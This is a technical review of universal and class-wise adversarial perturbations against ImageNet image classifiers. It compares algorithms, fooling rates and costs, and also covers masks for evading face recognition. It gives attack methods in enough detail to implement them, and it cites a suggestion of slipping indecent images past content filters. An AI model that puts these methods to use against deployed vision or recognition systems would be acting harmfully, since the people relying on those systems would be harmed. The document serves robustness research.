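# Universal adversarial perturbations at ImageNet scale: the cost of one per class, and how many shared ones are needed

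## How one perturbation can fool a classifier on many images

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Since about 2012 most classifiers have been neural networks, which compute a score (a logit) for every class and return the class with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported that a carefully chosen change to the pixels can make such a network return a different label, even though a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

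The first attacks computed a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single fixed pattern, added unchanged to each image, could change the label of roughly eight or nine images in ten on the networks of the time. An attacker can also choose something in between, such as one pattern per class or a small set of patterns shared by many images. These options differ a good deal in how much the attacker has to compute and store.

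Most large-scale experiments on universal perturbations use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 competition version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, fifty for each class, which the networks do not see in training. Researchers compute a perturbation on some of the training images and count how many validation images it fools the network on. Making one perturbation for each class takes more work on ImageNet, which needs a thousand, than on CIFAR-10, a popular dataset of small pictures that needs only ten.

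### Budgets and fooling rates

Every experiment limits how much a perturbation may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 10 in the maximum norm (ℓ∞) means that no value may change by more than 10. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used budgets of 10 in the maximum norm and 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. Each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average validation image, which is about 250 for the maximum norm and 50,000 for the Euclidean norm.

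A budget of 10 out of 255 has since become the popular choice, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). A perturbation that has to work on many images needs a larger budget than one made for a single image. When every image gets its own perturbation, a budget of 2 is often enough to badly degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier, according to *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018).

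Researchers usually score an attack by its fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The true label doesn't matter, so an image that the network already misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes to another wrong one, or even to the right one. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues instead report accuracy before and after the attack.

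The fall in accuracy and the fooling rate cannot be calculated from each other. VGG-16, a network from 2014, classified 70.9% of clean validation images correctly in their test and 22.5% under attack, so at least 48.4% of the images changed label. The fooling rate could be anywhere above that, because the two accuracies do not show how many of the 29.1% of images that were wrong from the start also changed label. An attack that lowers accuracy by 48 points in one paper may be similar in strength to one with a fooling rate of 78% in another.

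These scores are for untargeted attacks, which may produce any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, and its score is the share of images that receive that label.

### From one image to all images

An image-specific perturbation (also called "image-dependent" or "per-instance") requires a new optimisation for each picture, with access to the network while the optimisation runs. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, so the attacker only has to add the stored pattern to each picture.

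Image-specific and universal perturbations differ in degree. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compute a perturbation on a base set of K images and vary K. The perturbation is image-specific when K = 1 and universal when K is large enough. They also remark that no natural cutoff in the success rate separates a universal perturbation from one that works on a fair number of images.

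"Semi-universal" has two meanings in work on schemes between one perturbation per image and one for all images. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use it for a perturbation that works on a large fraction of the images of one class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 of them. *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses it for a small collection from which each image receives one perturbation, whatever its class. The two schemes have very different requirements. Here, "class-wise perturbation" means a perturbation for the images of one true class, and "shared set" means a collection of L perturbations, far fewer than the images, from which each image receives one.

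### Accumulating small steps: the 2016 algorithm

The universal objective is short. Let $x$ be an image from some distribution $\mu$ of natural images, $\hat k(x)$ the label that the network assigns to it, and $v$ the perturbation. The attacker looks for a single $v$ with

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The first condition sets the budget for the size of $v$, measured in the $p$-norm. The second requires a fooling rate of at least $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ is the largest share of images on which the attack may fail. The objective doesn't specify any classes or require the smallest possible $v$, so any pattern within the budget that fools enough images will do.

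The distribution of all natural images is out of reach, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work with a sample $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of training images and build $v$ up from many small pieces:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $v$ to it. If the label has already changed, leave $v$ alone and go on to the next image.
3. If the label has not changed, find the smallest extra step $\Delta v_i$, in Euclidean length, that carries $x_i + v$ across the nearest decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's label changes.
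4. Add that step to $v$. If the sum exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest vector that respects the budget. Under a maximum-norm budget of 10 this amounts to clipping every entry to the range from −10 to 10; under a Euclidean budget it shrinks the whole vector.
5. At the end of a pass over the sample, measure the fooling rate on it. Stop if the rate has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

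Step 3 takes the most computation, because a single pass through the sample can require solving an optimization problem for every image. For a deep network this problem is not convex, so the group solved it approximately with DeepFool, an earlier attack by three of the same researchers. DeepFool treats the decision boundaries near the image as flat, moves straight towards the closest one, and repeats until the label changes.

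Several passes are needed because the steps interfere with one another. A step that pushes image 900 over its boundary may bring image 12 back, and the clipping in step 4 can undo part of what earlier images contributed. Shafahi and colleagues observe that nothing guarantees that the outer loop converges, though in practice it did. The order of the images also affects the outcome. Five random orderings gave five different universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. They looked alike in style, but the normalised inner product of any two did not exceed 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles to each other. A network can therefore have many universal perturbations.

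In the main experiment, the group computed each perturbation on 10,000 training images, ten per class on average, and measured its fooling rate on all 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
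| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Under the maximum-norm budget, the perturbations changed more than 90% of the labels predicted by CaffeNet and VGG-F, the two shallowest networks. The order changes under the Euclidean budget, where VGG-16 did worst, so the table does not give a general ranking of the networks by robustness. The perturbations hardly overfitted, since their fooling rates on the validation images stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on the images used to compute them.

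The group tested whether a perturbation of this size would fool the classifier regardless of its direction. On CaffeNet, random vectors with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 fooled about 10% of the validation images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. The group estimated that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000, ten times as large, to move a typical image over its decision boundary. If the boundaries around different images pointed in unrelated directions, no single vector could do much better than a random one. The gap means that the boundaries are related, and the group found that the minimal perturbations of many images are concentrated in comparatively few directions.

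The patterns also worked on networks that were not used to compute them. The one from VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, including 73.5% on the similar VGG-16. The one from GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on only 39% to 46% of images. An attacker who does not know the target network can therefore still fool it, but on considerably fewer images than the table shows.

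### Gradient steps on batches of images

Handling one image at a time is slow, and later methods dropped the inner problem altogether. Shafahi and colleagues treat the perturbation much as one treats the weights of a network in training. They take the loss $\ell$ that the network's own training had minimised, average it over $N$ images, and adjust $v$ to make it as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{\ell(x_i+v),\,\beta\}.$$

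Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so without the cap β, a perturbation could score well by making the network extremely wrong about one image while having no effect on the rest. With the cap, an image adds nothing more to the average once the network is wrong enough about it, so raising the average further requires fooling more images. On Inception-V3, a 2015 network, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

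Each iteration takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to $v$, moves $v$ a small step along the gradient to increase the loss, and projects it back to the budget. Each batch requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which a graphics processor runs on all the images in parallel.

The group ran their method and the 2016 algorithm on the same 5,000 training images for ten passes each, with a budget of 10. On Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, validation accuracy fell from 69.7% to 40.7% under the older algorithm and to 19.8% under theirs. On VGG-16, it fell from 70.9% to 36.0% and 22.5%, respectively. The older algorithm took 9,856 seconds on Inception-V1 and 6,076 on VGG-16, while the new one took 482 and 953. The 2016 algorithm might have closed some of the accuracy gap if it had run until it reached a target instead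 of stopping after ten passes, but it would have taken even longer. The group's gradient method also lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 16.4% on ResNet-152 and from 78% to 20.1% on Inception-V3.

In 2020, Zhang, Benz and colleagues published a similar method in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. It updates the perturbation with Adam, a standard optimiser for network weights, and replaces the cross-entropy with the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. A floor on that gap serves the same purpose as β. At a budget of 10, they report fooling rates of 96.2% on AlexNet, 88.9% on GoogLeNet, 94.3% on VGG-16, 95.0% on VGG-19 and 90.1% on ResNet-152. The rates on the two VGG networks are about sixteen points higher than the 2016 figures.

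Part of the sixteen-point gain may come from a change of measure. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as the ratio of misclassified images to all images, which, read literally, includes images that the network had wrong before the attack. Their later survey lists the same numbers under the usual definition, the share of labels that change, so the wording may just be loose. The speed advantage does not depend on which measure they used.

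Training a generator network to output the perturbation, instead of optimising its pixels directly, gave similar fooling rates at about the same time. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 93.4% on the networks the generator was trained against.

### How many training images one perturbation needs

With 10,000 images, the 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of the validation set, and with only 500 it still fooled it on more than 30%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that 500 images is fewer than one per class, so at least half of the thousand classes contributed nothing to the perturbation. The fooled images could in principle all belong to the classes that did contribute, since those could make up as much as half of the validation set. The result therefore does not quite establish that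 the perturbation works on classes that were not used to compute it.

Later tables give lower figures. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) lists the same algorithm with 500 images at 16.6% on GoogLeNet, 19.1% on ResNet-152 and about 25% on the two VGG networks. The choice of images, the number of passes and code details could all contribute to the discrepancy, and the original figure comes from only one network. The results therefore support only a rough range, between a sixth and a third.

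Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with their gradient method on Inception-V3 and found that the attack became markedly stronger once there were more training images than classes. They made more passes over the small samples (100 for 500 images, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000), so less computation alone doesn't explain why the attack trained on 500 images was weak.

One explanation would be that each class has to be present. Another is that a thousand or more varied photographs are needed, whatever they show, and work by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They computed targeted perturbations on photographs from other collections and tested them on ImageNet. Averaged over eight target classes, perturbations for VGG-16 sent 75.0% of ImageNet images to the target when computed on ImageNet and 75.1% when computed on COCO, an object-detection dataset. On ResNet-152 the figures were 66.3% and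 65.7%. Photographs of places did slightly worse, and blank white images or random noise clearly worse. Using realistic pictures seems to matter more than using the right classes, at least for targeted attacks. The sample-size experiment was untargeted, so the two experiments are not fully comparable.

Better algorithms achieve much higher fooling rates from a small sample. In Yan and Tian's 500-image comparison, a 2023 method by Liu and co-workers that aggregates gradients from many small batches fools VGG-16 on 89.8% of images, GoogLeNet on 68.3% and ResNet-152 on 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that a method based on singular vectors passed 60% with only 64 images. Collecting data is therefore a modest part of the work of making one universal perturbation, but it matters more when an attacker wants a thousand of them.

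### Dominant labels and class features

Fooled images tend to collect in certain labels, although the objective allows any wrong label among the 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j wherever most images of class i ended up with label j. The graph fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed at a single label, which they called a dominant label. They had not specified these labels in the algorithm. They guessed that dominant labels occupy unusually large regions of the space of images and so are the easiest wrong labels to produce.

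Images that already have the dominant label will presumably keep it, so a single universal perturbation cannot be expected to fool them. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the validation set, so this effect explains very little of the 6% to 22% of images that the 2016 perturbations failed to fool at a budget of 10. On a ten-class dataset, the same effect would leave a tenth of all images unfooled, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from small datasets to large ones.

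The concentration on a few labels suggests that a universal perturbation may contain something that the network classifies as an object. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fed a network (VGG-19) a photograph alone, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores of all the classes each time. They then computed how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

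When a targeted universal perturbation was added to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the scores for the photograph was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, though less completely. With image-specific perturbations, the scores for the sum still resembled those for the photograph. The perturbation alone looked like noise to the network, because it had been fitted to that one picture and formed features only in combination with it. The group concludes that universal perturbations are features and that images act as noise to them. Their main plots follow a single randomly chosen photograph, so they illustrate the claim more than they measure it. The success of perturbations computed on unrelated photographs is better evidence, since an attack that depended on details of ImageNet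 pictures should have worked less well when computed on other photographs.

People can sometimes see the features too. A perturbation that targets "sea lion" shows shapes like sea lions when its contrast is increased. Park and colleagues examined this more systematically, mostly with ResNet-18 on a reduced ImageNet with ten broad classes such as dog, bird and truck. They cut 64 random patches from a universal perturbation and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the ones in which a person could most easily recognise the target class. They then shifted whole perturbations horizontally and vertically. Image-specific ones fell to chance level (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept part of their effect. One would expect roughly the same of a picture of a bird, which is still recognisable after a small shift.

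The features are crude, however. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose only dependable link to their labels was an added perturbation, and tested them on ordinary photographs. Networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained with universal ones reached 23.2%, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy fell quickly as each perturbation was computed on more images, to 34.3% with 16 images and 19.1% with 256, but recognisable shapes appeared only from about 64 images upwards. A perturbation that works on many images apparently lacks most of the fine detail that an image-specific one can use, and keeps only a rough sketch of a class. The group studied only targeted perturbations, but they argue that untargeted ones are probably similar, since those also tend to push most images towards one common label.

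This account and the geometric one from 2016 may describe the same thing, although they have been presented as rivals and the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists them separately. A direction that raises the "sea lion" score for almost any photograph is a feature of sea lions, and a great many images also have a decision boundary close by in that direction.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The results so far come from old networks. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-152 from 2015. The attacks have improved since then, but researchers still mostly test them on the same networks. Yan and Tian compare about fifteen methods at a budget of 10, using only networks from the familiar five. Four of the methods show how much the attacks have improved.

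| Method, ℓ∞ budget 10 | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated minimal steps, 2016 | 93.3% (CaffeNet) | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Mini-batch Adam, 2020 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient aggregation, 2023 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |
| No training images, 2025 | 94.0% | 60.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 65.5% |

The best single perturbation now fools these networks on 92% to 98% of images. The 2016 figures come from the original paper because the 2025 table has an error in its GoogLeNet entry.

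The last row is Yan and Tian's own method, which uses no data. They reason that a network of this kind alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear ones, such as ReLU, that cannot enlarge a disturbance, so any amplification must happen in the linear layers. Each linear layer stretches one input direction more than any other, and this direction can be calculated from the layer's weights. The method starts from artificial input, follows the disturbance that a candidate perturbation causes through the layers, and adjusts the perturbation until the disturbance aligns as closely as possible with the most-stretched direction at every layer.

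The result matches or beats the 2016 algorithm, which uses 10,000 images, on AlexNet and the VGG networks. It falls well short on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which have branches or skip connections. According to the paper's abstract, success drops by only 4% when the attacker can see half of the linear layers. This is true for AlexNet (90.0% against 94.0%) and roughly true for GoogLeNet, but success on VGG-16 falls from 93.4% to 67.1%.

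*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, January 2026) tested attacks on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a newer architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer.

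The transformer lost 23 points where ResNet-50 lost 45, but the attack is poorly suited to testing whether transformers resist universal perturbations. It is a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates a population of candidate patterns without using gradients. Instead of capping changes at ten levels per pixel, it penalizes the pattern's size more heavily as the search goes on. It draws each pixel's change from a range of one standard deviation of that pixel's values across images, which for photographs is several times ten levels. In the run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification score rose only from 0.52 in the first generation to 0.55 by the sixty-fourth, so the search mostly made the pattern fainter. The transformer may have withstood a universal perturbation, or it may only have withstood noise better than the older networks did. A gradient attack on it at a budget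 of 10 would give a comparable measurement.

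## One perturbation for each class

A fooling rate is an average over all classes, so it can be high even when the perturbation barely harms some of them. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at the classes separately in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*. They computed a universal perturbation for ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and 2,000 steps of Adam. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, some classes also kept high accuracy. This fits with how universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few dominant labels, which images in the little-harmed classes already have.

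The group then computed a separate perturbation from the images of each class. Accuracy fell to about 10% or below on every CIFAR-10 class, and CIFAR-100 showed the same trend.

The average gain is smaller than this suggests. The single perturbation had already lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 20.9%. If "bird" stayed near its original accuracy, the other nine classes must have averaged 12% or 13%, so the extra perturbations mostly lowered accuracy on that one class. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy under a single perturbation was 6.6%, so at most eight of the hundred classes could have stayed at 80% or more. An attacker who wants to harm a particular class has a better reason to make a perturbation for it, because a universal one may have little effect on that class.

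Benz and colleagues wanted class-wise perturbations for training more robust networks and did not test them on all of ImageNet. On a subset of ten ImageNet classes, a single perturbation left ResNet-18 with 49.0% accuracy, so class-wise perturbations would have had more room to lower accuracy, but the paper reports no class-wise attack there.

### A formula that needs only the weights

Computing a thousand perturbations by optimisation is slow. Gupta and colleagues instead use a formula that computes a perturbation for each class from the network's weights. It needs no training images and has no settings to tune.

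The derivation starts from a linear classifier, which gives class $i$ the score $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$ and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose that this is class $l$. To make class $i$ win instead, the attacker has to close the gap $f_l(x)-f_i(x)$. A perturbation $\Delta$ changes the gap by $(w_l-w_i)^\top\Delta$. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε, up where the entry of $w_i-w_l$ is positive and down where it is negative. This closes the gap by $\varepsilon\|w_i-w_l\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The smallest budget that reaches class $i$ is therefore

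$$\frac{f_l(x)-f_i(x)}{\|w_i-w_l\|_1}.$$

The class with the smallest value is the nearest rival, $t(x)$, and the best perturbation is

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(w_{t(x)}-w_l\big).$$

This expression depends on the image only through the choice of rival, so two images of class $l$ with the same nearest rival have the same best perturbation, however different they look.

Gupta and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on the image by replacing the nearest rival's weights with the average weights of all the other classes. The perturbation lowers the score of class $l$ relative to the average score of the other classes, without targeting a particular wrong label.

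A neural network is not linear, so the group also builds a linear copy of it. They keep the trained weights, delete the activation functions (such as ReLU), and replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region, with averaging. Every remaining layer is linear, so the whole copy computes $Ux+b$ for a single matrix $U$. Its row $u_j$ plays the part of $w_j$, and for a classifier with $K$ classes the perturbation for class $j$ is

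$$\Delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i-u_j\Big)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u-u_j),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of all $K$ rows. The second form follows because the two expressions inside the sign differ only by a positive factor, $K/(K-1)$. It has a simple reading. If brightening a pixel raises the score of class $j$ by more than it raises the average score, the perturbation darkens that pixel by ε, and otherwise it brightens it.

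Multiplying the layers to get $U$ would take a lot of computation because the full matrix of a convolutional layer is very large. Backpropagation gives the same result with less computation. In a linear network, the gradient of class $j$'s score with respect to the input is $u_j$ at every input, so Gupta and colleagues feed in a random image and run one backward pass per class. ImageNet requires a thousand passes, and they report that the computation takes seconds.

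### What the formula achieves on ImageNet

The formula computes the perturbations without using any photographs. At a budget of 10 out of 255, they fooled the network they came from on 51.7% of validation images for VGG-F, 47.3% for CaffeNet, 46.0% for VGG-16, 43.6% for ResNet-18 and 33.8% for ResNet-50. Random perturbations of the same size fooled the networks on 8% to 10% of images, so size alone doesn't explain most of the effect.

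The group compared three versions of the attack on VGG-16 to measure how much the approximations reduce the fooling rate. The first, an image-specific attack that treats the network as linear only near each image, fooled 99.43% of images. Replacing the nearest rival class with the average of the other classes lowered this to 96.23%. Linearising the whole network as well lowered it to 46.00%.

Ignoring the nearest competing class therefore makes very little difference, presumably because lowering the score of the current class is enough to let some other class win. The experiment does not separate two possible causes of the fifty-point fall: the final version uses neither the picture nor the true activation functions, whereas the 96.23% version still computes a new gradient for each picture. Averaging the real network's gradients over many images of a class would show how much of the fall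 comes from each cause, but that requires data.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, linearising raised the fooling rate from 81.45% to 87.49%. The budget was much larger there (0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1). The group also measured the flatness of each boundary between digits by fitting a plane to points on it. For 38 of the 81 boundaries, the plane explained at least 90% of the variation. They infer that decision boundaries in neural networks are largely linear. This is a reasonable description of their small MNIST network, but the fall on VGG-16 suggests that it does not apply well to networks of that size.

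Fooling rates on VGG-16 also varied widely between classes around the 46% average. In 77 classes, the perturbation fooled the network on fewer than 20% of images, and in 37 classes on more than 80%. Each class has only fifty validation images, so the measured rate for a class with a true rate of 46% would typically be off by about seven points, which is too little for chance alone to explain 77 classes below 20%.

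Classes that are hard to fool on one network tend to be hard to fool on others. A class's fooling rate differed by 10.96 points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18. If both networks have a similar spread of rates, two unrelated sets would differ by around 20 points, so the agreement is considerable. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to misclassify with universal perturbations. However, they tested only perturbations computed with one formula, and an optimised perturbation might fool some of those classes easily.

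### Why these rates are not a ceiling

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 78.3% of validation images with one universal perturbation, compared with 46.0% for the formula's thousand class-wise perturbations at the same budget. This gap reflects the formula more than the class-wise approach. An attacker can use the same perturbation for every class, so the best class-wise set must do at least as well as the best universal perturbation. Gupta and colleagues' transfer results also show how far the formula is from the optimum. The perturbations computed from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% of images, slightly more than those computed from VGG-16 itself.

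Optimised class-wise attacks do much better. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use perturbations that change the model's label for images of one class to one chosen label. On ResNet-50, with a budget of 15, these worked on close to 100% of the images, averaged over four pairs of ImageNet classes. Producing a chosen label is harder than producing any wrong label, but the budget was 1.5 times that of Gupta and colleagues.

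Class-wise perturbations can add little when the universal fooling rate is already high. The best single perturbation from 2023 fools VGG-16 on 98.4% of images at a budget of 10, so using one for each class could raise the average by at most 1.6 points. There should be more to gain at smaller budgets or on networks that resist universal perturbations better, but how much is unknown because none of these papers measured an optimised, untargeted perturbation for each of the thousand classes.

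Optimising the perturbation makes training data necessary again. With a fixed number of iterations and an extra term to protect other classes, the double-targeted attack moved 50% of the source class when it had 50 training images per class, 86% with 250 and 96% with 1,000.

### Who knows the true class

To use class-wise perturbations as intended, the attacker must know each picture's class before choosing which perturbation to add. Benz and colleagues (2021) conclude that these perturbations "cannot be used as an attack" in practice, because the true class is unknown when the network is in use. Gupta and colleagues list the same requirement as a limitation of their method.

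The objection holds for an attacker who has to alter a stream of unsorted pictures, for example by tampering with the software between a camera and a classifier. The attacker could label each picture by running a copy of the network on it, but a single backward pass through that copy would then give a perturbation fitted to the picture. In Gupta and colleagues' test on VGG-16, perturbations of this kind fooled the network on 96.23% of images. Using the stored patterns from their formula instead would avoid the backward pass but lower the fooling rate by fifty percentage points.

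Gupta and colleagues reply that an attacker can do without the label when the aim is to suppress one class. The attacker adds the perturbation for class $i$ to every picture so that the network does not classify it as $i$. This works in principle, but it needs only one perturbation, so it does not justify making the other 999. It is also only as reliable as the perturbation for that class, and for 77 classes on VGG-16 the formula's perturbation failed on more than 80% of images. The group suggests using this method to get indecent pictures past a filter, but reports no test on such a filter. The person uploading such a picture would normally know what it shows anyway.

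That suggests a better reply, which is that many attackers do know the class. Someone who puts a sticker on a coffee mug knows that it is a mug. Benz and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 in 2020 with a printed circular patch whose pixels could take any value. On ImageNet images, the patch for mugs made VGG-16 classify 96.0% of mugs as "chocolate sauce", along with 41.6% of images of other things.

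People who want to hide from face recognition also know whose photographs they are altering. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) computes one mask per person, which that person can add to all later photographs. Gupta and colleagues' formula doesn't apply here, because a face recognition system usually has no fixed list of people, so a new person has no row in the matrix $U$. The system instead turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and finds the stored photograph with the most similar features. Zhong and Deng therefore compute the mask by pushing the features of the masked photographs as far as possible from the features of that person's ordinary photographs.

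They computed masks for 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities from at most ten photographs each, with a budget of 8. They tested the masks on other photographs, using six recognition models that were not used to compute them. A mask succeeded if the best match was a different person. The fairest test of whether personal masks help is to compare them with a single shared mask computed with the same basic objective. For masks computed on their ArcFace model, the average success rate over the six models for ordinary people was 71.1% with personal masks and 46.0% with the shared one. For celebrities, the rates were 51.3% and 50.4%, practically no difference. Their best method for personal masks raised the success rate to 76.5% for ordinary people and about 59% for celebrities.

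Knowing the class thus helped a great deal on one dataset and hardly at all on the other. *AdvCloak* (2023) later reported about 89% for two image-specific methods, 73% for a person-specific one and 28% for a universal one. Because these are different methods, the gaps do not isolate the effect of making a mask person-specific. The image-specific masks took about two seconds of computation per photograph, while the person-specific one took 0.05 seconds per person and no further computation for each new photograph.

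Anyone who tampers with labelled training data also has access to the labels. *Trainwreck* (2023) computes one perturbation per attacked class to push that class's training images towards the most similar other class. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) reports that adding the same noise to all training images of a class, even random noise, can stop a network from learning the real content, because the network learns to recognise the noise instead. This result is about training, so it doesn't show that the noise would fool a classifier that is already trained. Class-wise perturbations are also a test problem for optimisation methods, where the experimenter has the labels from the start. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) uses MNIST digits from three classes for such a test.

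Choosing the wrong perturbation may matter less than the objection implies. Benz and colleagues noted in 2021 that a class-wise perturbation is still very effective against other classes. In their 2020 experiment on ResNet-50, the perturbations that moved nearly all images of the source class to one label also moved 74.5% of the images of other classes to that label. An attacker with perturbations like these could often succeed without knowing the class, but a single perturbation would then achieve most of what a thousand could.

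### Perturbations that spare the other classes

An operator will notice if a classifier suddenly gets almost everything wrong. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a class-discriminative perturbation, meant to fool the network on a chosen group of classes without changing its answers on the others. The attacker adds the same pattern to every picture and doesn't need to know its class, because the difference in effect comes from how the network responds.

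Zhang and colleagues' survey says Gupta and colleagues' method makes class-discriminative perturbations, but nothing in the method's formula preserves accuracy on the other classes. Leaving those classes out of the computation doesn't preserve it either. When Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation only on images of five CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

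Their method therefore uses images of both kinds, with a separate loss for each:

1. Draw half of each batch from the attacked classes and half from the rest.
2. For an attacked image, measure how far the score of the originally predicted class exceeds the highest other score, and try to reduce this to zero. Once another class wins, the image has no further influence.
3. For any other image, use the cross-entropy loss to keep the original prediction.
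4. Add the two losses, adjust the perturbation with Adam, and scale it back to the budget.

The equal halves matter because the two aims conflict. With batches drawn at random from all 100 classes, the five attacked classes supplied only a twentieth of the images and lost 8.0 points of accuracy. With equal halves, the attacked classes lost 48.8 points and the other 95 lost 17.3.

The researchers attacked five groups of three ImageNet classes, with a budget of 15. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for two of the four networks.

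| Attacked group | VGG-16, attacked classes | VGG-16, other classes | ResNet-152, attacked classes | ResNet-152, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 69.3 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| Sharks | 53.3 | 16.8 | 61.3 | 12.9 |
| Frogs | 46.0 | 19.5 | 48.0 | 17.2 |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 42.7 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Space objects | 20.0 | 18.5 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

The effect on aircraft is clearly selective, but on VGG-16 the attack on space objects harmed the other classes almost as much as the targeted ones. Even the selective attacks are not very stealthy at this scale. ResNet-152 lost about 118 correct answers on the 150 validation images in the three aircraft classes. It also lost about 8,000 on the 49,850 images in the other 997 classes, where accuracy fell by 16.1 points. Overall accuracy would drop from 78% to about 62%, which an operator who checks it would surely notice.

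The double-targeted attack has a similar problem. It moves one class to a chosen label and uses an extra loss term to protect the other classes. Across ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and four networks, it moved about 75% of source-class images to the chosen label, but also about 16% of all other images. On the validation set, some 8,000 images would receive a label that is correct for only fifty. Giving more weight to the protective term helps up to a point. On ResNet-50, doubling it reduced the effect on other classes from 21.4% to 9.0%, while success on the source class fell only from 94% to 90%. With ten times the weight, the attack stopped working altogether.

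In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) had earlier found the same conflict with a similar method and the same budget. On four ImageNet networks, their perturbations moved 71% to 86% of the source class's images on average, but also moved 24% to 37% of other images.

Spillover was much lower on specialised datasets. When Akhtar and colleagues made a face recognition network mistake one person for another, the attack worked on 81.6% of that person's photographs and affected only 1.9% of other people's. In one of Benz and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, the attack moved every image of the source class and fewer than 2% of the others. Both groups suggest that the images themselves explain the low spillover. Faces fill most of the frame, and signs of one type look nearly alike, so a perturbation can fit one class closely. ImageNet photographs of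 a single class vary much more in background, angle and lighting.

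## What a thousand perturbations cost to store, train and choose between

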